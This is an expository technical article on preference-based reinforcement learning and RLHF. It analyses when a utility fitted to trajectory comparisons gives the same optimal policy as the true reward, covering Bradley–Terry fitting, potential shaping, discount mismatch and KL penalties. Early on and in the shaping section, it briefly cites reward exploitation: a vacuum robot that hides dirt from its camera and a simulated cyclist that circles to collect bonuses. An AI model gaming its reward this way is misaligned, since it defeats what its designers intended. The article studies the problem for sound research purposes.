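# When a learned utility over trajectories yields the same optimal policy as the true reward

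## What does a learned utility have to match?

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent from comparisons of its behaviour, without a numerical reward written in advance. An evaluator, usually a person, looks at two records of what the agent did and picks the better one. From many such choices, the method fits a utility, a function that scores any record of behaviour, and then trains the agent to score highly on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fine-tune large language models, grew out of this work, and papers still use both names for some of the same methods.

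The evaluator judges by their own standard, called the true reward. The learner sees only the comparisons, not the true reward. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the utility does not have to reproduce the true reward, as long as it leads to the same optimal policy. How much this helps depends on what "the same optimal policy" means and on whether the true reward has the simple form that most algorithms assume.

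Comparisons are appealing because rewards are hard to write by hand. In one of the survey's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded once all the dirt is gone, but it detects dirt only through a camera, so it may cover the dirt up. In another, a program that plans cancer treatment ought to put avoiding the patient's death above everything else. An infinitely negative reward for death breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number.

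### States, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function P(s' | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives the reward R(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …).

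The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less and keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode never ends. Preference-based methods that add up scores step by step tend to set γ to 1. Wirth and colleagues explain that an evaluator comparing whole trajectories should not have to consider discounting, and that these trajectories are finite anyway.

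A policy is optimal if no other permitted policy has a higher expected return. Which policies are permitted can affect which are optimal, because a policy that remembers the past can sometimes do better than one that sees only the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition, which requires an optimal policy to choose a best action in every state, including states it never visits. A policy can therefore earn the maximum expected return and still not be optimal under this definition.

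The process is named after the Markov property, which holds when the probability of the next state, given the current state and action, does not depend on anything earlier. A reward can also be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current transition. A history-dependent reward also depends on earlier events that the current state does not record. Stationarity is a separate condition that requires the same rule to apply at every time. If a courier earns double for deliveries before noon and the state does not include the time, the reward is non-stationary, even though nothing the courier did earlier affects it.

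In a small example of a history-dependent reward, an agent runs two errands, each at place A or place B. The possible trajectories are AA, AB, BA and BB. The evaluator wants one visit to each place, so AB and BA are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The state records only which errand is next, so when the agent sets out on the second errand, the state does not include where it went for the first. Going to B then completes a trajectory worth 1 if the agent went to A first and 0 if it went to B first, even though the state and action are the same in both cases.

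Others have studied the same structure. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses four policies, labelled AA, AB, BA and BB, to distinguish what different kinds of objective can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes an earlier case from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in two states.

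### From comparisons to a policy

A preference-based learner faces the same kind of process, but without the reward function. In the general procedure that Wirth and colleagues outline, the learner begins with an initial policy and an empty set of comparisons. In each round it draws starting states, runs the current policy from them to collect trajectories, chooses a pair and asks the evaluator which is better. It adds the answer to the set and refits the utility to all the answers so far. It then computes a policy that maximises the expected utility and uses it to collect trajectories in the next round. The utility can therefore change every round, and the learner's behaviour largely determines which trajectories the evaluator judges.

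Evaluators can also compare single states or single actions, but whole trajectories are the most common choice. Wirth and colleagues consider them the least demanding for the evaluator, who can look at outcomes and need not predict them. The difficulty passes to the algorithm, which has to work out which steps made one trajectory better than the other. A common solution is a per-step utility, which scores each state and action separately and adds up the scores:

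U(τ) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + U(s₂, a₂) + …

This has the same shape as an ordinary return, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise it.

People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so the learner also needs a model of how the utility produces answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the evaluator prefers τ₁ to τ₂ as

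P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(τ₂) − U(τ₁))).

Two trajectories with equal utility are each preferred half the time. If one has a utility 1 higher than the other, it is preferred about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 raises this to about 95%. The learner then picks the utility under which the recorded answers are most probable. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with a deep neural network as the utility. The survey tabulates several alternatives, including a loss that penalises every pair in which the preferred trajectory's utility is not at least 1 higher than the other's.

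### The claim and its limits

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues warn that a learned utility is not directly comparable to an approximation of a reward function. They write that it may be subject to "concept drift" if the estimate of the evaluator's criterion can change over time. In machine learning, that term usually refers to a change in what a model has to predict, but here it refers to a change in the estimate, which can occur even when the evaluator's criterion stays the same.

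They add that the evaluator may be judging by a true reward that nobody can reconstruct, because it may lack the Markov property. They argue that the learner can use a different function instead, as long as it "induces the same, optimal policy". They call this function a utility to distinguish it from a fixed reward function.

This definition of success is hard to fault. If the policy that maximises the learned utility is also the best one by the evaluator's standard, the evaluator loses nothing from differences between the utility and the true reward. But the definition doesn't show that fitting a utility to comparisons will succeed. For that, the learner has to be able to represent a suitable utility, the comparisons have to lead the learner to it, and training has to find its optimal policy.

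According to the survey, it is in general unclear how the error on comparisons relates to the quality of the policy, since the policy is subject to the dynamics of the environment and the utility is not. The field nevertheless assumes that maximising expected utility yields trajectories the evaluator prefers. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose survey continues the earlier one, say that researchers "(tacitly)" assume the learned utility induces the same optimal policy as the true reward. They also point out that the learner fits the utility to predict comparisons but then uses it to train an agent, so the resulting policy may be suboptimal.

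*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states what one must prove to show that reward-learning data suffice for a given use. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate, such as a ranking of trajectories, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. Even with unlimited data, a learner can only narrow the candidates down to rewards R' with f(R') = f(R*), where R* is the true reward. The data suffice when every such candidate also satisfies g(R') = g(R*). This depends on both the kind of data and the use, so it must be checked case by case.

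The survey says the learner need not reconstruct a true reward that lacks the Markov property, but many of the methods it covers still fit a per-step utility, which has the Markov form. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the utility into immediate scores is error-prone if the evaluator's standard does not have that form. Not having to reconstruct the true reward helps such a method only if some per-step utility has the right optimal policy, and for some preferences no Markov reward does.

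### How much agreement is enough

A reward often has several optimal policies, so "the same optimal policy" is ambiguous. The weakest reading is that the utility and the true reward share at least one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) show in *Value Alignment Verification* that this is too weak, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. It therefore shares an optimal policy with any other reward, yet an agent that maximises it may do anything. In the errand example, a utility that gives all four trajectories the same score has AB and BA among its optimal choices, as the evaluator wants, but an agent trained on it could equally well run both errands at A. A more common and less extreme form of this problem is a utility that ties a good policy with a bad one.

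A stronger requirement is that the two functions have exactly the same optimal policies. Any policy that maximises the utility is then optimal for the evaluator as well, however the algorithm breaks ties. This is slightly more than a trainer needs. Brown and colleagues count an agent as aligned if every policy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the human's, even if the converse fails. A utility that puts AB alone at the top meets this condition. It wrongly ranks BA lower, since the evaluator likes both equally, but the agent still does something the evaluator fully approves of. If the utility has only one optimal policy, that policy just has to be optimal for the true reward too, so the survey's singular "policy" is harmless in that case.

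The strongest requirement is that the learned utility rank all policies by expected return in the same order as the true reward does. Two rewards that give the same ranking have the same optimal policies. But Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment larger than a single state with two actions, there are two rewards that share their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

How a utility ranks suboptimal behavior also matters, because training seldom ends at an exact optimum. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the optimal policy, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square, though most people would mind the first far more. In the errand example, a utility could score AA only slightly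 below AB and BA and still have the right optimum. A learner that had settled on AA would then gain almost no utility by switching, although the evaluator considers AA worthless.

The right target depends on what the utility is for. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong account of the motives behind good behaviour is tolerable for someone who only wants to imitate it, but not for someone who wants to know what a person actually prefers. All three targets are also relative to an environment, so changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor can break an agreement that held during training. The one-way condition of Brown and colleagues is enough for a user who only wants good behaviour in the training environment and expects to find a true optimum. A user who wants to learn preferences, expects the environment to change, or may not find a true optimum has reason to ask for more.

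### What can change

So far, both the true reward and the utility have been fixed. In practice either may change, and the ways they change are easy to confuse.

A true reward can vary within an episode even though the evaluator's standard never changes. The errand reward varies because the value of a trip to B depends on the trip before it, and a reward that depends on the time of day varies too. Wirth and colleagues observe that the Markov assumption fails easily when the evaluator knows more about the state than the policy does. A person who watches both errands has this extra knowledge. Their answers follow a fixed, simple rule, but will appear inconsistent to a learner that uses only the current state and action.

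An evaluator's standard can also change between episodes. Suppose B raises its prices, and the evaluator now wants both errands done at A. The old comparisons contradict the new ones, and a learner that pools them under the Bradley–Terry model will treat the contradiction as random error. A deeper difficulty is that "the true reward" no longer refers to one thing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single static reward function, and asks which preferences, or which aggregate of them, a system should optimise when a person's preferences change. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the goal remains underdetermined until someone makes assumptions about which of the evolving preferences count. The survey's criterion, that a learned utility match the optimal policy of the true reward,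 can therefore be applied only after someone has specified which reward is the true one.

The reward model changes whenever the learner refits it, even if the evaluator's preferences stay the same. After a single comparison that puts AB above AA, a utility that favours B for the second errand fits the data without error. A later answer that puts BA above BB contradicts that utility, so the learner has to revise it. Wirth and colleagues had this drift in mind. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it makes the agent's learning environment non-stationary, which can cause failures of its own. They suggest learning rates that do not shrink to zero, so that the policy can keep adapting as the estimate changes.

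## Which changes to a utility leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Suppose for now that the evaluator's standard and the reward model both stay fixed. The learned utility will still rarely match the true reward exactly, but only some differences change the optimal policy. Doubling every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while squaring every score can change it, even when all the scores are positive and so stay in the same order.

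### Preferences over lotteries

Each policy yields a probability distribution over trajectories, because the environment's responses and the policy's actions can be random. Economists call such a distribution a lottery. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a person's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* applies their theorem to an agent's histories and lists its four axioms. In the axioms, pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

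- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the evaluator prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a judgement, but having no view does not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
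- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some p the evaluator is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

People were sceptical of the independence axiom when the theorem was new. The paper defends it with an example of two coins that have the same bias. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should want to flip the apple coin, whatever the bias.

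By the theorem, an evaluator's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility U such that the evaluator always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. This utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. In other words, the only other utilities that represent the same preferences are those of the form

V(τ) = aU(τ) + b, with a > 0.

These transformations preserve the entire ranking of policies because the expected value of V under any policy is a times the expected value of U, plus b. If one policy has a higher expected value than another under U, it also has a higher expected value under V.

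The converse follows from continuity. Take the best trajectory and the worst one, and suppose the evaluator is not indifferent between them. For every other trajectory τ there is some p at which the evaluator is indifferent between getting τ for certain and a gamble that yields the best trajectory with probability p and the worst otherwise. Any utility that represents these preferences must therefore satisfy

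U(τ) = p · U(best) + (1 − p) · U(worst).

Choosing utilities for the best and worst trajectories determines the utilities of all the others. Choosing these two values is equivalent to choosing a and b.

Some plausible standards violate continuity. In the cancer-treatment example, an evaluator who wants to avoid death above all else would accept severe side effects for certain rather than take any chance of death to get milder ones. No p makes this evaluator indifferent, so no finite utility for death fits. With any finite utility the designer picks, the agent will accept some risk of death in exchange for milder side effects. If mild side effects are worth 10, severe ones 6 and death −1,000, it will accept a risk of up to about 0.4%.

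### When a ranking is enough

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern for the claim that a scalar utility always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable. A scalar utility here is a function that gives τ₁ a higher number than τ₂ exactly when the evaluator prefers τ₁.

For a utility to represent an evaluator's preferences, the evaluator must be able to compare every pair of trajectories, and the preferences must also be transitive. An evaluator who prefers AA to AB, AB to BA, and BA to AA can compare every pair, but no three numbers fit those preferences. If the preferences are transitive and the number of trajectories is finite, we can build a utility by numbering the trajectories from least to most preferred, giving tied trajectories the same number.

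A utility built this way is only ordinal, so the values 1, 2, 1,000 fit a ranking of three trajectories as well as 1, 2, 3 do. A cardinal utility also captures the relative sizes of the gaps, but it requires preferences over lotteries that satisfy the independence and continuity axioms. The survey's claim therefore holds for utilities that rank trajectories, provided transitivity is also assumed. But the policy in the survey maximises expected utility, and a ranking of trajectories is not always enough to determine which policy does that.

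If nothing happens by chance, the ranking of trajectories by utility is enough to determine which policies are optimal. In the errand example, the agent is certain to get whichever of the four trajectories it chooses, so an optimal policy chooses one with the highest utility. Applying any strictly increasing function to the utility doesn't change which trajectories rank highest.

Now suppose that there are three possible outcomes, worth 10, 6 and 0 to the evaluator. The agent can take a safe option that always leads to the 6, or a risky one that leads to the 10 or the 0 with equal probability. The risky option has an expected value of 5, so the safe one is better. Suppose the learned utility is the square of the true value, divided by 10:

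| | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Learned utility | 10 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 5 |

The learned utility ranks the three outcomes correctly, so it would predict the evaluator's choice between any two of them. But an agent that maximises expected learned utility takes the gamble, which the evaluator considers the worse option. By the true values, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the best outcome exceeds 60%, but under the learned utility the threshold is 36%. The two therefore lead to different choices when the chance is between 36% and 60%.

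Skalse and colleagues also conclude, in general, that error-free comparisons of trajectories reveal only how the trajectories rank, which is not enough to determine the optimal policy when the environment is stochastic. Whether real comparisons reveal more depends on how evaluators make mistakes.

Distorting a per-step utility can change the optimal policy even when nothing is left to chance, because policies are compared by their total scores. Suppose one route scores 2 and then 2, and another scores 3 and then 0. The first has the higher total, 4 against 3. Squaring each step's score keeps the individual scores in the same order, but the totals become 8 and 9, so the second route now has the higher total.

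Adding a constant to each step's reward can also change the optimal policy. If the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If we add 2 to every step's reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. The total rises by 2 for each step taken, so every trajectory's utility shifts by the same amount only if all trajectories have the same length. In a process that never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1, adding a constant b to each step's reward raises every return by b/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy doesn't change.

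### Potential shaping

Much larger changes to the individual scores can also leave the optimal policy unchanged. The main result of this kind comes from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise learn slowly. The agent can learn the wrong behaviour from these extra rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

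In Klassen's simplified version, an agent loses 1 point for every move, gets 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that repeats these two moves often enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

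F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state of higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back loses it. Suppose the potential rises by 3 with each position along the cyclist's route and γ is 1. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back earns −4, for a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

The proof is a matter of adding up. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses come to

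[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. For a trajectory of n steps, the shaped utility is therefore

U′(τ) = U(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, which no action can influence. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), can depend on the agent's actions, because they can affect where and when the episode ends. This term shrinks to zero if episodes never end, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. If episodes do end, the usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

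Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that nonzero potentials at terminal states can change the optimal policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If we omit the current state's potential, which is the same for both choices, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore picks the state with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ points out that the same problem arises when episodes stop at a time limit. The state where such an episode stops needs a potential of zero in that episode, although it can keep its usual potential in others.

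Under these conditions, potential shaping meets even the strongest of the three standards of agreement, an identical ranking of all policies. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not just the optimal one. The expected return of every policy therefore falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states that shaping preserves the order of all policies' returns.

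*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shaping can give a net reward for going round in a circle, though it is often described as giving none. With discounting, a loop of n steps from s back to s earns a total bonus of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. The agent gains nothing overall, because the loop also delays the later bonuses, and discounting shrinks their total by exactly the amount gained.

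It is therefore hard to judge a learned utility by its individual scores. In an extreme case, Φ(s) is the highest expected return obtainable from s. Every optimal action then scores 0 on average, and every other action scores less. If the true reward is 100 at the goal and 0 before it, the resulting utility gives 0 for reaching the goal by the best route, yet both have the same optimal policies.

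Shaping can also change the ranking of trajectories without affecting the optimal policy. If episodes can start in two places with different potentials, the shaped utility may rank a poor trajectory from one place above a good trajectory from the other. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so its behaviour doesn't change. If all starting states have the same potential, shaping subtracts the same constant from every trajectory's utility, which is an affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues prove that two per-step rewards give the same preferences over lotteries of trajectories exactly when they are related by positive scaling and shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, apart from differences on transitions that the agent can never reach.

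### One environment or every environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than positive scaling and potential shaping may lead to a suboptimal policy. A user who trains in a single environment can make such assumptions, and many more transformations are then safe.

Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. Let R₁ be the original reward. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies in a given environment exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

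E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality if and only if a is optimal in s under R₁. The expectation is over the next state s′. They call this an optimality-preserving transformation.

Ψ acts as a new value function. We can construct such an R₂ by choosing any number for each state, then setting the rewards so that optimal actions attain that number and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. For example, if an agent chooses once among three actions with rewards 10, 6 and 0, we can replace those rewards with 10, −50 and 9.9. The best action stays the same, although the worst is now a close second. The survey remarks that the utility need only induce the same optimal policy, and these are all the changes that requirement allows when the true reward is Markov and the environment never changes.

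Skalse and colleagues also define a narrower class of changes called S′-redistribution, which can alter the reward for each possible next state as long as the average reward for the transition stays the same. Suppose a courier service delivers half of its parcels and loses the rest. A delivery is worth 10 and a loss 0, so sending a parcel is worth 5 on average. A learned utility that gives 0 for a delivery and 10 for a loss has the same average, so an agent choosing between this service and a sure 6 will correctly decline the service under either function. If the service improves and delivers 90% of its parcels, the true average rises to 9 and the agent should use it, but the average under the learned utility falls to 1, so an agent following that utility would still decline.

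The paper's transfer theorem generalises this example to any true reward, training environment and deployment environment. For any choice of average deployment rewards for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, there is a utility that has those averages in deployment but differs from the true reward only by S′-redistribution in training. That utility therefore yields the same optimal policy as the true reward in training.

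The table lists the main classes of transformation for a Markov reward and a fixed discount factor. "Every environment" means that the transition probabilities may change after the transformation.

| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies in the original environment? | In every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping, with zero potential in terminal states | Yes | Yes |
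| S′-redistribution | Yes | No |
| Any change on transitions that cannot happen | Yes | No, since they may become possible |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Yes, and no other change does | Not in general |
| Increasing function of each reward that keeps zero at zero | Not in general | Not in general |

A per-step utility U(s, a) does not depend on the next state, so S′-redistribution is not possible and the transfer theorem no longer applies in that form. The potential-shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does depend on the next state, so U(s, a) can include only the bonus's average over next states, calculated with the training environment's transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the bonuses no longer cancel, and the optimal policy may change too.

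### Fitting without a discount and training with one

The discount factor γ appears in the shaping formula, so the guarantee holds only if γ stays the same. Preference-based methods often break this condition by fitting the utility to undiscounted sums and then passing it to a reinforcement learning algorithm that discounts.

Discounting can make an agent choose what the evaluator likes less, even when the utility is exactly right. Suppose the agent can earn 1.0 now or 1.2 nine steps later. With γ = 1, waiting is better. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 1.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.76, so the agent takes the 1.0. At this discount factor, a delay of four steps is enough to reverse the choice. The agent would wait nine steps only if γ were above about 0.98.

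The result also depends on which step the fitted utility rewards. With γ = 1, only the total reward matters, so a utility that awards the 1.2 on the first step of the slow route fits the evaluator's judgements of whole trajectories as well as one that awards it on the last step. An agent trained with γ = 0.95 takes the slow route only under the first utility. The two utilities differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 1.2 on the states along the slow route.

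A little algebra shows how far this can go. Suppose the fitted utility contains a shaping term for the discount factor γ₁ used in fitting, and the agent trains with γ₂. The term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is a shaping term for γ₂, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The remainder is an extra reward for entering s′. This reward can be large even if γ₁ and γ₂ are very close, because the potential can be arbitrarily large.

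Theorists have studied the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour by assuming a model of how they act. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if potential shaping doesn't change the model's predictions, assuming the wrong discount factor can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The paper adds that if the two discount factors are close, the policies will "presumably" be similar. But Skalse and Abate later measured how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and found that such models are not robust to any error in the discount factor. These worst-case results require a utility with enormous potentials, which a learner that favours small or smooth scores may never arrive at.

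Changing the reward can in principle compensate for a change in the discount factor. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that for any reward and any two discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct a new reward that has the same optimal policies under γ₂ as the old reward had under γ₁. One such construction adds (γ₁ − γ₂) times the expected optimal value of the next state to each action's reward. This leaves the sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, which determines the best action, unchanged. But it requires the optimal values, which means having already solved the original problem.

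The simpler remedy is to keep the discount factor the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests using the evaluator's own discount factor both to infer the reward and to train the policy. The authors call this guidance speculative, and evaluators may not have a discount factor to copy. In a popular model, people discount hyperbolically, meaning their discount rate falls as the delay grows, and no single γ reproduces that.

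### The effect of a KL penalty

Developers who fine-tune language models usually do not maximise the learned utility alone. They also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, write the objective for a prompt x as

E[r(x, a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

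where a is a response drawn from the policy π, r(x, a) is its reward, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the terms used here, the prompt and response together form a short trajectory and r is the utility.

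This objective has an exact solution:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective and rearrange. It becomes λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, and that term is greatest when π equals π*.

The solution depends on r/λ, so rescaling the utility changes the policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, λ is 1, and one response scores 1 point higher. The trained policy chooses the better response about 73% of the time. Doubling every score raises this to about 88%, and multiplying every score by ten raises it to more than 99.99%. Without the penalty, all three utilities have the same optimal policy, which always gives the better response. Li and colleagues use this dependence on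 r/λ to simplify their analysis by dividing the whole objective by λ and treating r/λ as the reward.

Adding a constant to the utility still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. The ratio of the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt depends on the difference between their scores, so at a given λ, no other change to the scores of responses that the reference policy can produce preserves the optimal policy.

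Errors in the scores of lower-ranked responses therefore matter too. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to three responses, their true scores are 2, 1 and 0, and λ = 1. The optimal policy under the penalty chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A learned utility that scores them 2, 1.9 and 0 ranks them in the same order, but its optimal policy chooses them about 49%, 44% and 7% of the time.

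Potential shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged under a KL penalty. Skalse and colleagues analyse a bonus for choosing actions at random, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a policy that picks all actions with equal probability. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the division by the total cancels it, just as it cancels a constant. They list positive scaling among the changes that do alter the resulting policy. Rescaling the utility is safe only if λ is rescaled by the same factor, so a developer who switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as far apart, without changing λ, has in effect halved the penalty.

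## What do comparisons of trajectories reveal about the utility?

An agent that acts under uncertainty needs to know how much trajectories differ in utility, as well as how they rank. One comparison shows only which trajectory the evaluator prefers. Repeated comparisons of the same pair can also show the size of the difference, but only because evaluators make mistakes.

### Inferring the scale from mistakes

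Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator picks the better trajectory more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. Let p be the proportion of comparisons in which they prefer τ₁ to τ₂. Rearranging the model's formula gives

U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) = log(p / (1 − p)).

With unlimited answers, the learner knows the exact probability p that one trajectory is preferred to another, so it also knows the exact difference between their utilities. It doesn't need answers about every pair, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If chains of comparisons link all the trajectories, only one additive constant remains unknown, and it doesn't affect the optimal policy.

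Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward for each step up to potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, except on transitions the agent can never reach. If the evaluator also compares fragments of every length, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Nobody would ask for some of these comparisons in practice, such as one between a single step and an empty trajectory, which has a return of zero.

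Both results assume that the learner knows how error-prone the evaluator is. If it doesn't, it can recover the utility only up to a positive factor, which can change the optimal policy when training includes a KL penalty. The results also depend on the exact form of the errors. If an evaluator picks the worse trajectory 10% of the time regardless of the gap in utility, the comparisons reveal only a ranking.

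Large gaps are hard to measure even when the model is correct. The three outcomes in the earlier gamble were worth 10, 6 and 0. Under the model, the evaluator wrongly prefers the 6 to the 10 about 1.8% of the time, and the 0 to the 6 about 0.25% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons of each pair, that is about 18 mistakes for the first pair and two or three for the second. The learner has to infer the relative sizes of the gaps from these few mistakes.

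A more basic problem is that this scale measures how reliably the evaluator tells trajectories apart, which need not match how much risk they would accept. Suppose the evaluator values the best, middle and worst outcomes at 10, 6 and 0 when weighing gambles, and so prefers the middle outcome for certain to an even chance of the best or the worst. On video, the best outcome is easy to recognise, but the other two look alike. The evaluator therefore prefers the best to the middle 95% of the time, the middle to the worst 73%, and the best to the worst 98%. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers with utilities of 4, 1 and 0. An agent trained on these utilities values the even gamble at 2 and the certain middle outcome at 1, so it gambles. It would gamble whenever the chance of the best outcome exceeded 25%, whereas the evaluator would want at least 60%.

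The data would not reveal this error, because the fitted model predicts every answer correctly. Comparisons of trajectories can test whether a logistic function of some set of scores predicts the evaluator's choices, but testing whether the evaluator also weighs gambles by those scores requires comparisons between gambles.

### Comparisons without mistakes

An evaluator who makes errors as the Bradley–Terry model describes reveals more than one who never errs, whose comparisons reveal only a ranking of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing fragments of different lengths still helps when the evaluator never errs, because comparing a single step with the empty trajectory shows whether that step's reward is positive or negative. In some environments, comparisons of summed rewards also reveal the ratios between rewards. In others, the comparisons would come out the same if each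 step's reward were transformed by any increasing function that maps zero to zero.

The learner must still assign a number to each trajectory. If the answers are error-free, no utility makes them most probable, because doubling every score always makes them more probable. A penalty on large scores solves this problem, but the gaps between scores then depend partly on the penalty.

Suppose an evaluator compares the three outcomes equally often and always prefers the better one. Let b, m and w be the learned utilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes. The learner minimises

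ℓ(b − m) + ℓ(m − w) + ℓ(b − w) + c(b² + m² + w²),

where ℓ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley–Terry loss for a gap of d, and c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Now replace b, m and w by −w, −m and −b. The first two gaps swap places, the third stays the same and so does the penalty, so the total doesn't change. The function is strictly convex and therefore has only one minimum, which this replacement must leave where it is. Hence m = −m and w = −b, which means that m is zero and lies exactly halfway between the other two.

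Changing c changes only the spread of the utilities. They are about 1.35, 0 and −1.35 with c = 0.1, and about 2.9, 0 and −2.9 with c = 0.01. In both cases, an even gamble on the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 0, the same as the middle outcome. The two options therefore rank equally, although the middle outcome is worth 6 and the gamble is worth only 5 on average. They would still rank equally if the middle outcome were worth 9 or 1.

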